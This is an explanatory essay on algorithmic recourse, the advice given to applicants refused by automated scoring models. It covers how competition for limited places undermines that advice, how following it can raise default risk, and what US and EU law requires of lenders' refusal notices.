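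Which of these is most useful depends on the action. If she repays an extra $1,000 and the bank refuses her anyway, she at least owes $1,000 less, so a margin of safety is reasonable to recommend for debt. An extra year of study that still ends in refusal is a much greater loss, so someone considering it has a greater need for a date the bank will keep to.

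## Will a completed action be honoured when places are limited?

An applicant can complete a recommendation on time, return to the same model with nothing else changed, and still be rejected if the decision-maker has limited places and gives them to the highest scorers. Unlike a driving test, where the standard is fixed and one learner's pass doesn't affect another's result, admission to a course with 30 places depends on rank, so the cutoff is the 30th-best applicant's score. If rejected applicants improve, next year's cutoff may rise, or more people may reach the old cutoff than the course can take.

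Suppose a foundation awards two one-year grants every year, and anyone may apply again. Ann scores 14, Ben 12, Clara 10, David 9 and Eva 6. Ann and Ben win, so the cutoff is 12, and the foundation advises the other three to reach 12. The next year the same five people apply, and Clara, David and Eva have all reached 12, gaining 2, 3 and 6 points. Ann wins one grant, and the foundation draws lots for the second among the four applicants tied at 12, so each has a one-in-four chance. The combined gain of 11 points gives Clara, David and Eva a three-in-four chance that one of them wins, and it lowers Ben's chance of winning again from certainty to one in four.

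The cutoff is still 12, so the foundation described it correctly, but reaching it is no longer enough. If 12 were a fixed standard, the foundation would fund all five.

Ann and Ben did nothing to defend their positions in this example. *Strategic Ranking* (2021) analyses applicants who all choose how hard to work while taking account of everyone else's choices. In equilibrium, each applicant keeps the same rank as before, and therefore gets the same reward. If all five grant applicants gained three points, Ann and Ben would win again. The analysis assumes that applicants value effort only for the reward their rank brings, but someone who learns a language to qualify still benefits from knowing it even if she is rejected.

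### Fifty rounds of competition

*Setting the Right Expectations*, by João Fonseca and colleagues, is an early attempt to simulate this kind of competition over time. They started with 100 invented applicants. In each round, the ten with the highest scores got places and left. Everyone else was told the easiest way to reach that round's cutoff and could act on it before the next round, when eight to 12 newcomers joined. They ran each combination of settings 20 times, for 50 rounds each time.

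Their measure, recourse reliability, covers people who had been rejected and came back with a score at or above the previous cutoff:

reliability = number of these people who get a place / number of these people

If 20 people reach the old cutoff and six get places, reliability is 30%.

Fonseca and colleagues varied how people responded to recommendations. Under "binary" adaptation, a person either does exactly what the recommendation asks or does nothing. Under "continuous" adaptation, a person may fall short of the target or overshoot it. Effort could be constant, so that each person's willingness to act doesn't depend on the size of the task, or flexible, so that people closer to the cutoff are more likely to act.

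With binary adaptation and constant effort, the cutoff hardly moved, but reliability always declined. Reliability was close to zero when each person had at least about a 50% chance of acting in each round and at least nine newcomers arrived for the ten places. Everyone who acted reached the same score, as Ben, Clara, David and Eva did, and people who lost the tie kept that score and competed again in the next round. Advice can therefore be unreliable even when the cutoff is stable.

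Continuous adaptation produced fewer ties and generally better reliability, though reliability often fluctuated sharply. With constant effort, the cutoff fell over time when only eight or nine newcomers arrived in each round. Advice is reliable when the cutoff falls, but people who follow the advice do more than they need to. Flexible effort tended to reduce reliability, because people just below the cutoff acted more often and crossed it together. Only a few settings produced recourse that stayed reliable.

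Easier advice was generally less reliable, because more people completed it. (The paper's summary of its results has this the wrong way round, but its definitions and its explanation of the near-zero cases both support this reading.)

The simulation also suggests that a decision-maker can expect the cutoff to hold only if the number of people above it next time matches the number of places. If a college has ten places on a course and expects four newcomers to beat the old cutoff, it has room for six people who followed its advice. Fonseca and colleagues recommend estimating these numbers and telling applicants their chance of success. They add that a college could choose its class size to keep the cutoff stable.

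These results show what can happen under rules of behaviour that the researchers chose. The model's scores didn't measure any real ability, because the researchers trained the model on randomly generated outcomes. Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) reported in a follow-up paper, *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, that they knew of no public dataset on real cases of recourse.

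### Whom to advise, and what score to set

If reaching the old cutoff isn't enough, a decision-maker could set a higher target, advise fewer people, or do both. Jabbari, in September 2026, proposed a method that makes both choices together. For each rejected applicant, the program decides whether to send a recommendation and what score it should aim for. It tries to minimise

average cost − λ × acceptance rate

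Both terms cover everyone rejected in the first round, including people who get no advice. Jabbari calls the acceptance rate "validity", but it is broader than the success rate of completed recommendations. The number λ sets how much effort an extra acceptance is worth.

The grant example shows why the two choices belong together.

| Advice | Total points gained | Average number of grants won by Clara, David and Eva |
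|---|---|---|
| All three aim for 12 | 11 | 0.75 |
| All three aim for 13 | 14 | 1 |
| Only Clara aims for 13 | 3 | 1 |
| All three aim for 15 | 20 | 2 |
| Clara and David aim for 15 | 11 | 2 |

Advising only Clara to reach 13 wins as many grants as advising all three to do so, with less than a quarter of the effort. Advising Clara and David to reach 15 takes the same 11 points as the original advice but wins two grants instead of three quarters of one. If each point costs 1 and scores are whole numbers, the best choice under the formula is to advise nobody when λ is below 3, only Clara when it is between 3 and 8, and Clara and David when it is above 8. Eva never gets advice, because someone else could win the same grant with less effort.

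With thousands of applicants, a program can't compare every combination, and changing one person's target can move the cutoff for everyone. Jabbari therefore replaces each yes-or-no decision with a probability of acceptance that rises smoothly around the cutoff t. The program finds the value of t at which the probabilities add up to the number of places, k:

a₁(t) + a₂(t) + … + a_N(t) = k

If higher targets push the sum above k, t must rise until the sum equals k again. The program calculates how far a small change in the advice would move t, adjusts the advice, and repeats this 500 times, but it may still miss the best solution.

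Jabbari tested the method on two invented populations and four public datasets, two about credit and two about income. One of the income datasets, ACSIncome, covers 195,665 people in California. In the standard setup, the top 40% get places. After the rejected applicants have acted, everyone competes again, including those who succeeded the first time. The size of a change is the straight-line distance between a person's old and new profiles, and nobody's change can exceed a fixed limit.

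When everyone who could raise their score to the old cutoff did so, they spent effort, but the acceptance rate was hardly higher than it would have been with no recourse. Clara at least had a chance, because Ben's score was exactly 12. In a large population, nearly all successful applicants score above the cutoff, so someone who only just reaches it is still behind them in the competition for the same places.

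Higher targets led to higher acceptance rates, particularly when people had larger budgets. On ACSIncome, raising the budget from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the acceptance rate from 9.6% to 51.4%, while the average cost rose from 0.05 to 1.11. At the larger budget, a much simpler policy that set one target for everyone able to reach it achieved about the same acceptance rate at an average cost of 0.61. Personal targets produced the highest acceptance rates in the experiments, but they often required people to use nearly their whole budget.

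The total number of places didn't increase when 51.4% of the people rejected at first succeeded. There are places for 40% of the population, so at most two thirds of the other 60% can succeed, and only if they replace everyone accepted before. At 51.4%, they take about 77% of the places, so roughly three quarters of the people accepted at first lose theirs. Jabbari acknowledges that these people can lose out, but the formula doesn't include their losses. A foundation that also cares about Ann and Ben would have less reason to advise Clara and David to reach 15.

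Choosing whom to advise saved a lot of effort. On one of the invented populations, Jabbari kept the learned targets but advised everyone who could reach theirs. The average effort rose from 0.148 to 0.223, while the acceptance rate rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%. The effort spent by people who were then rejected more than doubled. Competition also eases if some people ignore their advice. On the German credit data, when half of the advised applicants acted, total effort halved but the acceptance rate fell by only a third, from 31.2% to 20.9%.

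### Unequal access to advice

Selecting whom to advise can leave some groups with less advice than others. On the Adult income data, Jabbari's method advised 83.9% of eligible men and 66.7% of eligible women, where "eligible" means able to reach the old cutoff within the budget. Compared with no recourse, the acceptance rate rose by 23.1 percentage points for rejected men and 11.4 for rejected women. Women's average cost was lower, at 0.161 against 0.276 for men, but the average includes people who got no advice and therefore had zero cost, so it doesn't show that women's recommendations were easier.

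The formula has no term for equality between groups, so it does not prevent such a gap. A decision-maker could add such a term, but the number of places would stay the same, and advising more women to aim for them would reduce other applicants' chances.

Even if everyone gets advice, people who start further behind may need longer to benefit. Bell and colleagues simulated an advantaged and a disadvantaged group over 20 rounds. Each round had 100 places and 100 newcomers, so people who took longer to succeed had to compete with more newcomers. The selection rule accepted similar shares of both groups, which would pass a common test of fairness. When both groups tended to make equal efforts and the gap in starting qualifications was largest, successful members of the disadvantaged group had spent 1.64 times as much effort and waited about 1.6 rounds longer than successful members of the advantaged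 group. When the disadvantaged group tended to make twice the effort, its members succeeded only slightly sooner than the advantaged group's.

Bell and colleagues tried dividing the places between the groups in proportion to their size, and breaking ties in favour of whoever had been trying longest. With equal effort, this reduced the effort ratio from 1.64 to 1.21 and nearly eliminated the difference in waiting time. Like the draw for the second grant, these rules determine who gets the places without adding any. They may also mean accepting people with lower scores, a drawback that the simulation didn't measure.

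### Reliable advice for fewer people

Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, measured how much a decision-maker loses by making its advice reliable. Their program learns by trial and error what target score to set after each round. The simulated applicants can fail to make a change, wait before reapplying, or give up. They are more likely to give up if the target is far away or they have been rejected several times.

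One test used applicants based on the German credit data. The table compares the learned targets with ordinary advice to reach the last cutoff. Feasibility is the share of rejected applicants who completed their recommendation and reapplied. The last two rows come from multiplying the published averages, so they are approximate.

| | Last cutoff as target | Learned target |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 78% | 40% |
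| Reliability | 43% | 89% |
| Completed the recommendation and got a place | about 34% | about 36% |
| Completed the recommendation but were rejected | about 44% | about 4% |

The learned targets made the advice twice as reliable, but about the same share of rejected applicants got places. The main benefit was that far fewer people completed a recommendation without getting a place. But some applicants will have tried to reach the harder target and failed, and neither measure counts their effort.

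A decision-maker that wants its advice to work for longer must set even harder targets. Ceccon and colleagues held reliability at about 95% in simulations with invented applicants. Feasibility was 71% when the advice had to work only in the next round, but 45% when it had to work for five rounds. When features were harder to change, the figures were 30% and 25%. A university that gives a doctoral applicant several years to publish a paper must also allow for more rivals, and therefore ask for a stronger application.

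A target that allows for competition can be lower than the previous cutoff. In one run, the program set a target of 0.60 after a round with a cutoff of 0.63, and everyone who reached the target got a place. Adding a fixed safety margin to the cutoff would have made applicants do more than necessary. However, Ceccon and colleagues have no proof that their program will find the best targets, and it may give real applicants poor advice while it is still learning.

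Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi (2024), in *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport*, suggest giving people different targets. They compare ordinary recourse to a navigation app that sends every driver down the same fast road. Their method spreads rejected applicants across a band of profiles just beyond the model's boundary, in the same proportions as the people already there and with the least total effort. This prevents crowding at the boundary and avoids recommending unusual profiles. But they don't model a fixed number of places. If the foundation gave Clara, David and Eva targets of 15, 14 and 13, it would avoid a tie between them, but it still couldn't fund all three.

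A decision-maker could also reserve places for people who complete its recommendations. Suppose a university sets aside four places, and each person it advises has a 25% chance of completing the recommendation, independently of the others. If it advises 16 people, it can expect four to finish, but there is a 37% chance that more than four will. To keep that risk below 5%, it can advise no more than nine people. If 60 rejected applicants asked for advice, the other 51 would get none. The university could advise all 60 if it set a target that very few of them would reach, but the advice would be useless to most of them.

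With a fixed number of places, a decision-maker may be unable both to advise everyone and to honour every completed action. If it advises everyone, it may have to reject many of those who do what it advised. To keep its word, it may have to advise fewer people or ask more of them, even if it gains nothing by withholding advice. It could instead add places, or take them from newcomers and people it would otherwise accept.

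### Sharing applicants among several providers

Applicants can often go to more than one bank, school or clinic, so if one is full, another may have a place. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, study how a central planner could match rejected applicants to providers with limited places.

Suppose two banks have one place each. The first applicant could qualify at Bank A for a cost of 1 or at Bank B for a cost of 2. The second could qualify at A for 1 or at B for 5. If each were advised separately, both would be sent to A, where only one can succeed. A planner would send the first applicant to B and the second to A, for a total cost of 3, compared with 6 for the reverse.

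In the full method, matching applicant i with provider j has a value of

w_ij = e^(−γ × c_ij)

where c_ij is the cost of the easiest recommendation and γ sets how quickly the value falls as cost rises. The planner chooses the matches with the highest total value, without exceeding any provider's capacity or matching anyone twice. Khotanlou and colleagues compare this total with the ideal, in which everyone goes to their easiest provider and capacity is unlimited. In the example, with γ = 1, the best matching achieves 68% of the ideal. If Bank B could transfer its place to Bank A, the planner would achieve 100%.

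The larger tests used 200 applicants, 15 providers and 200 places, with data on credit card customers and criminal defendants. The table shows the share of the ideal value that the planner achieved.

| | Credit card customers | Criminal defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Original places | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| Some places moved, with a penalty for each move | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| Places moved freely | 100% | 100% |

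Moving places helped this much because there were enough places for every applicant, though often at the wrong provider. If there were fewer places than applicants, some applicants would get nothing however well the planner distributed the places. The percentages also depend on γ, so 84.1% doesn't mean that applicants spent 16% more effort than in the ideal case.

The planner can also give more weight to people who face the highest costs. On the defendant data, this doubled the lowest value any matched person received, from about 0.06 to 0.12, and reduced the total by only 3.4%. This fairness measure leaves out anyone left unmatched.

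Matching would make recourse more dependable if each provider reserved a place until the applicant had completed the recommended action, though the place may go unused if she never finishes. Matching also requires a planner who knows everyone's costs, applicants who go where they are sent, and providers with no preferences. A city might be able to coordinate its schools or training programmes this way, but competing banks are much less likely to hand over lending capacity to each other.

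### Where competition doesn't matter

None of this applies to a lender that accepts everyone who meets a fixed standard of risk, as the lender in Olckers and Walsh's model does when it can't offer recourse. If the bank in the loan example works this way, the applicant who pays off $6,000 qualifies with a score of 12, even if a thousand other people do the same. The bank can advise all of them without making anyone's recommendation less reliable, though it may still withhold advice for reasons such as profit.

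Competition also matters little when only a few people follow advice. If 20 people improve their scores in a contest with 10,000 applicants and 4,000 places, they can push out at most 20 others, so the cutoff will barely move. The 20 still have to beat the newcomers, but a target slightly above the old cutoff may be enough.

A lender can also combine a fixed standard with a limit on how much it lends. It might approve everyone who scores at least 12 until it has used up its funds for the year, then turn away people who would have qualified a month earlier. If the letter mentions only a score of 12, an applicant can't tell whether this could happen to her. The letter should state whether 12 is the lender's standard or just the lowest score it accepted this year, and whether the lender could run out of funds before she has paid off the debt.

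## Can recourse harm the people who follow it?

A bank could advise every applicant it rejects on how to get a loan, keep all its promises, and still leave some of them worse off, because a loan helps only borrowers who can repay it. Ustun and colleagues raised this problem in 2019. They describe a model that denies a loan to a consumer who would probably default. If the bank tells her how to change the decision, following the advice could harm her unless it also improves her ability to repay. If it does, she gets a loan she can afford and the bank gets a better customer.

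### A higher score or a better borrower

Suppose the bank's formula also gave two points for each credit card, because past borrowers with several cards usually repaid. The applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $14,000 has no cards and is six points short. She could bring her score to 12 by opening three card accounts in an afternoon and never using them, or by spending a year paying off $6,000.

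Suppose her chance of repaying a new loan is 30% now and would be 70% if she owed only $8,000. The change to her unused cards would leave it at 30%. A program that minimizes effort will recommend the change to her cards, and she will probably default on the new loan. She would then owe that loan on top of her old debts, and the default on her record could block later applications.

Ustun and colleagues suggest that the bank list every action that wins approval, estimate from past data how each one affects repayment, and recommend only those likely to help. They also suggest checking the model itself by measuring how hard it is to win approval through features that affect creditworthiness, such as income, and whether it gets easier when people can also change something like their social media presence. If it gets much easier, the model rewards changes that don't improve creditworthiness.

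### Why moving people to the threshold can add mistakes

Advice that truly improves applicants can still lead to more defaults. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, compare a classifier's risk with and without recourse. The risk is its expected loss, which in the simplest case is the share of people it gets wrong:

risk without recourse = P(f(X₀) ≠ Y)

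risk with recourse = P(f(X) ≠ Y)

X₀ stands for a person's original features, X for their features after any recommended action, and Y for the true outcome. A lender makes an error when it refuses someone who would have repaid or approves someone who defaults.

The result depends on how the action affects Y. Fokkema and colleagues call the case compliant when a person who reaches a new profile becomes as likely to repay as people who had that profile all along. In the defiant case, the person's chance of repaying stays the same, as with the unused cards. Fokkema and colleagues avoid calling this "gaming" because someone may follow a recommendation in good faith and still be no more likely to repay.

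One of their examples has two equally large groups, one deserving acceptance and one not, whose features follow overlapping bell curves. The best possible classifier misclassifies about 12% of people. The table shows this example for 1,000 loan applicants, assuming everyone the bank rejects follows its advice.

| | Loans repaid | Defaults | Refused, but would have repaid | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
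| No recourse | 438 | 62 | 62 | 124 |
| Recourse, compliant case | 688 | 312 | 0 | 312 |
| Recourse, defiant case | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Without recourse, the bank rejects 500 people, of whom 438 would default. The recommendation that requires the least change moves each of them to the decision boundary, where the best classifier is least certain because the chance of repaying is 50%. The bank then approves all 500, and 250 default. If only half of them acted, there would be about 218 mistakes in the compliant case.

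Fokkema and colleagues prove that recourse raises the error of any optimal classifier in both cases if larger changes take more effort and at least some rejected people act. For nearly optimal classifiers, the result holds if a clear enough majority of the rejected people who act would otherwise have defaulted.

Recourse can therefore reduce mistakes when the model was wrong about most of the people it rejected. Experiments on three public datasets produced both results. The table shows error rates, averaged over ten runs, before and after every rejected person followed a recommendation from Wachter and colleagues' method.

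| Data | Logistic regression | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 21% → 30% | 15% → 5% |
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 27% → 40% | 19% → 21% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 17% → 5% | 7% → 7% |

Only about 7% of people in the Give Me Some Credit data got into financial distress, so a bank that approved everyone would do better than the logistic regression model. Recourse helped there by getting nearly everyone approved. The trees' result on the census data is harder to explain. The theorems for nearly optimal models assume scores that change smoothly, but a tree's scores jump, so a person who crosses the threshold may end up with a score well beyond it.

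In these experiments, Fokkema and colleagues assumed the compliant case and used a separate model to estimate how likely each person was to have a good outcome with their new profile. They didn't follow anyone who had acted on advice.

### Is the error rate the right test?

Recourse can make mistaken decisions more likely without leaving people worse off, but Fokkema and colleagues call it harmful whenever it raises the risk of a mistake. If an applicant's chance of repaying rises from 10% to 80%, for example, the chance of a mistake rises from 10% when she is refused to 20% when she is approved, so her improvement counts as harm by their measure.

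The error rate counts refusing a future defaulter as equal to making a loan that is repaid, but a lender profits only from the loan. If it gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default, it makes 438 − 62 = 376 without recourse and 688 − 312 = 376 in the compliant case, where the gains from the extra repaid loans equal the losses from the extra defaults. In the defiant case it makes nothing. The compliant result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a lender doesn't lose, on average, from people who truly improve.

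Applicants may take yet another view. In the compliant case, 250 of the 500 people who act get a loan and repay it, and the other 250 default. Whether acting is worth the risk depends on how much a default would harm them and how badly they need the loan. Fokkema and colleagues leave assigning different losses to applicants and lenders for later work, and note that counting the effort of following advice would make recourse look worse.

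The 50% figure also depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A lender that loses three times as much from a default as it gains from a repaid loan would approve only people with at least a 75% chance of repaying. In the compliant case, a quarter of those who just reached that threshold would default, instead of half.

Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is unsuitable for wide adoption unless it is nearly always beneficial. Few kinds of financial advice would meet that standard. But their results do show that a bank shouldn't treat a profile right on the threshold as a safe goal for the borrower.

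### A lender that prepares for recourse

A bank that expects people to follow its advice can change its classifier in advance. Suppose everyone within three points of the threshold will raise their score to reach it, and nobody further away will. If the bank raises the threshold from 12 to 15, people who score between 12 and 15 will raise their scores to 15, and people below 12 will stay where they are. The bank then lends to exactly the people it would have approved without recourse.

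If the extra points don't reflect any real improvement, the bank makes as many mistakes as before, and the effort is wasted. Fokkema and colleagues prove that recourse in the defiant case brings no gain in accuracy for families of classifiers that a lender can shift in this way. In the compliant case, the borrowers between 12 and 15 become less likely to default, so the bank makes fewer mistakes. The burden falls on people who would have been approved anyway, as it does when Olckers and Walsh's lender sets extra requirements. The applicant with a score of 6 gains nothing, because she is now nine points short instead of six.

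### Recommending only real improvement

Another response is to change what the program looks for. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse*, the 2022 paper by König and colleagues, illustrates the idea with a hospital that admits visitors without a recent test only if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. Cough drops would suppress a visitor's symptoms and might change the prediction, but only something like vaccination would change the risk of infection. The method searches for the action with

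minimum cost(a; x) subject to P(Y = 1 after a, given x) ≥ γ

where γ is the required chance of a good outcome, such as repaying. The condition replaces the model's approval with the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. Since changing a symptom can't change its cause, the program recommends only actions on causes.

With γ set at 0.8, the program would reject both the three credit cards, which leave the applicant's chance of repaying at 30%, and paying off $6,000, which raises it only to 70%. It could recommend paying off $9,000 if that would give her an 85% chance. This would be safer than a recommendation that stops at the threshold, but she would have to pay off $3,000 more.

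She also needs the bank to approve her. König and colleagues prove that if the model's average prediction for people who take the action matches their chance of a good outcome, their chance of approval is at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t)

where t is the predicted chance of repaying that the bank requires. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% will get approval. When the recommendation uses detailed causal knowledge about one person, the ordinary model may fail to recognise her improvement. König and colleagues therefore suggest a separate model for returning applicants, which also takes into account their earlier record and the action they took.

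They tested the method on four artificial or partly artificial datasets, with ten runs of 200 people each. The table compares it with standard causal recourse, which aims only for approval. Both methods used full causal knowledge and a target probability of 90%.

| Data | Good outcome, standard | Cost | Good outcome, improvement-focused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features are causes | 47% | 2.36 | 90% | 3.70 |
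| One feature is an effect | 24% | 2.24 | 91% | 3.00 |
| Programming skill | 0% | 0.10 | 96% | 10.38 |
| Covid risk | 0% | 0.55 | 89% | 1.61 |

The model accepted everyone who followed the standard recommendations. In the first row, nobody could raise their score without a real improvement, yet fewer than half ended up with a good outcome, as we would expect from Fokkema and colleagues' compliant case. Setting a higher target largely solved this problem. On the first three datasets, models retrained on the same data still accepted at least 96% of people who followed improvement-focused recommendations, compared with about 70% of those who followed standard ones. On the Covid data, standard recommendations did better, with 100% accepted compared with 89%.

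For programming skill, standard recourse recommended changes to a person's GitHub profile, such as adding more commits (recorded changes to code), while the new method recommended a degree or more experience. The new method's recommendations required about 100 times as much effort, according to scores that König and colleagues chose. The difference matters to a skilled programmer whom the model has rejected by mistake, because updating her profile would correct the mistake and another degree would waste her time. König and colleagues accept that fooling a model isn't always wrong, for instance if the model performs a morally questionable task.

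All this depends on knowing what causes what. Advice tailored to one person requires a full structural causal model that includes the outcome. A less precise version uses a diagram of the causes instead, and predicts the average effect on people who share the features that the action doesn't change. It also requires that no hidden factor influences two of the variables, which is difficult to test. A bank that wrongly believed credit cards made people repay would still recommend the cards under this method.

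### Training the model and the advice together

König and colleagues leave the bank's ordinary model largely as it is. They point out that making it rely less on features people can easily manipulate may reduce its accuracy, because those features can be good predictors. Avasarala and colleagues instead change the model to account for the effects of its recommendations. Their program fits a formula to the data, works out the recommended action, predicts how that action would change people's features and true outcomes, and fits the formula again. It repeats this until the formula stops changing.

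With their cost function, the recommended action is

a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w

Here w contains the formula's weights, G describes how a change in one feature spreads to others, C describes how hard each feature is to change, and κ sets how strongly people respond. If people opened credit cards without becoming more likely to repay, the formula would overestimate their chances of repaying, and retraining could reduce the weight it gives to credit cards.

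They tested this on partly artificial loan data with seven features, and on records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, which they condensed into six features. On both datasets, the retrained formula predicted outcomes better than one that ignored the effects of recourse, and its advantage grew as people responded more strongly. In the loan data, savings changed substantially even though they couldn't be changed directly, because features that affect them changed.

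The experiments measured prediction error and the sizes of the changes, not whether more borrowers repaid. In the Taiwan data, even the "true" outcome was a probability from another model. The equation for *a* includes nothing about the individual applicant, so everyone gets the same advice. If everyone opens two cards, the number of cards distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones as well as it did before, and a bank could subtract the same number of points from every score. The paper's formula has no constant term that would allow this, so its weights have to change instead. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the missing constant term.

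Avasarala and colleagues assume that the causal diagram is known and estimate the strength of each link from ordinary records. They also prove that retraining converges, but for these datasets the proof covers only values of κ below about 0.00000001. In practice, retraining often converged at much higher values. On the loan data, complete retraining failed to converge when κ was 5, 10 or 15, while a version that adjusted the weights in small steps still converged.

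### Costs outside the model

An applicant may follow sound advice, get the loan, repay it, and still regret what she gave up. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, by Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan, describes someone who is considering a new job with better health insurance when a lender tells him that he would qualify for credit if he had been in his current job longer. The advice is correct about the loan, but following it means giving up the better insurance. Similarly, the applicant in the loan example could pay off $6,000 by emptying her savings. The bank's formula doesn't include savings, so her score would be 12 whether or not she could still afford to repair her car.

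These effects can also be good. A higher income helps with more than credit, so an applicant may reasonably prefer to earn more even when the bank calculates that another change would be easier. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind this kind of advice, one of which is that a feature matters only to the decision at hand.

Another assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. "Increase your income" could mean working longer hours, asking for a raise or changing jobs. Changing jobs resets the applicant's length of employment, which may also affect the decision.

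Lenders assume that they can compare features using only the spread of values in their data. One lender might treat a year in a job as equal to $5,000 of income, and another as equal to $10,000. Neither figure measures how hard it would be for an applicant to wait a year or get a raise. Someone who follows a lender's advice to get a raise might need six months of exhausting work, when they could have qualified by staying in their job for the same six months.

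Finally, such advice usually assumes that the model is stable, that moving in the recommended direction always helps, and that the only possible answers are yes and no. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, so someone who overshoots the target could end up worse off. Approved loans also carry different interest rates. A bank could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning that a different change would qualify her for a cheaper one, and she might never learn that she had overpaid. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender free to choose the target could steer applicants towards the rate that earns it the most.

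### Is it paternalistic to withhold advice?

If some advice is harmful, a bank might withhold it for the applicant's own good. One objection is that this decision belongs to her. Recourse is supposed to give people more control over their lives, and she knows things the bank doesn't, such as whether her sister would help with the repayments or she needs a car to keep her job.

Barocas and colleagues show that giving advice doesn't avoid the problem. Any short list of changes leaves others out, so the lender has to judge which ones would suit the applicant, a judgment they call "paternalism in the name of autonomy". The lender could judge better if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade the applicant's privacy. People do give lawyers private information and let them make important decisions, but lawyers have a duty to act in their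 clients' interest, a duty that lenders generally don't have.

That difference weakens the case for letting a bank stay silent for the applicant's sake. She can't tell whether the bank is protecting her or itself. The figures from Fokkema and colleagues don't justify silence either, because a population in which half the borrowers default will include people for whom the loan is well worth the risk.

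Still, a bank can decline to recommend something without being paternalistic. It loses money when borrowers default, so it has its own reason not to encourage people to open credit cards they won't use. A recommendation also suggests that an action is worth taking. Leaving the cards out of a list of recommendations is different from hiding that the model rewards them, especially if an applicant asks why she was refused.

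Ustun and colleagues note that, despite worries about gaming, American laws require lenders to give reasons for refusals, and credit bureaus offer simulators that show people how different changes would affect their scores. If the bank has a reasonable estimate of the default risk, it could tell the applicant that paying off $6,000 would be enough for approval, but that about three in ten borrowers in that position default, and that paying off $9,000 would halve the risk. She could then choose for herself. If the bank is unwilling to tell her that three unused credit cards would get her the loan, it should stop giving points for them.

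## What does the law require, and what else could secure recourse?

A law on automated refusals could require a bank to do any of four things: give its reasons, review the decision, recommend a route to acceptance, and accept anyone who completes that route. As of December 2026, US federal law requires a lender to give reasons for refusing a loan. European Union law requires an explanation and, if the applicant asks, a human review. Neither requires the bank to recommend a route or to lend to someone who has followed one.

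### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply with it. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a refusal notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. The lender can't just write that she failed to reach the required score. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* says the requirement was meant to help refused applicants learn where their credit status is deficient.

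The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation of this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*. Under it, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the period was too short.

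The applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $14,000 might therefore get a letter that lists "income" and "debt" without figures. The order of the reasons could also mislead her. One method the CFPB accepts compares each part of her score with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose those people earn $50,000 and owe $13,000 on average, which gives them 25 points for income minus 13 for debt, or 12 in total. She gets 20 points for income, five fewer than they do, and loses 14 for debt, one more than they do. The bank would list income first, even if paying off $6,000 would be much easier for her than earning another $12,000.

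A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her dispute errors in her credit report. If the bank used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. Correcting the report can change the result when she reapplies, but the bank has no general duty to review its original decision. Her rights also depend on where the data came from. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a borrower refused because of her rental history, whose rights depend on how the lender obtained the record.

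In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that using a complex model didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) warned them against picking reasons from a sample form if those weren't the real reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Regulation B and its official interpretation remain in force, so a lender must still give accurate reasons, whatever model it uses. The bureau amended the regulation in April 2026, but the summary of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* mentions no changes on notices, only on discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes.

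Some states are going further. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). Colorado's Department of Law has adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). In Colorado, the applicant would see that the bank had recorded debts of $14,000 and could object if the figure was wrong, but she would still have to guess how much to repay if it was right.

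### Explanation and review in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Under Article 22, a bank may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or if the applicant explicitly consents. The bank must then let her ask for human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

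These rights are weaker if an employee takes a real part in the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this exception in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

In February 2025 the same court explained what "meaningful information" requires, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that CK was entitled to a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data had been used and how. Neither a complex formula nor an account of every step in the calculation would be enough.

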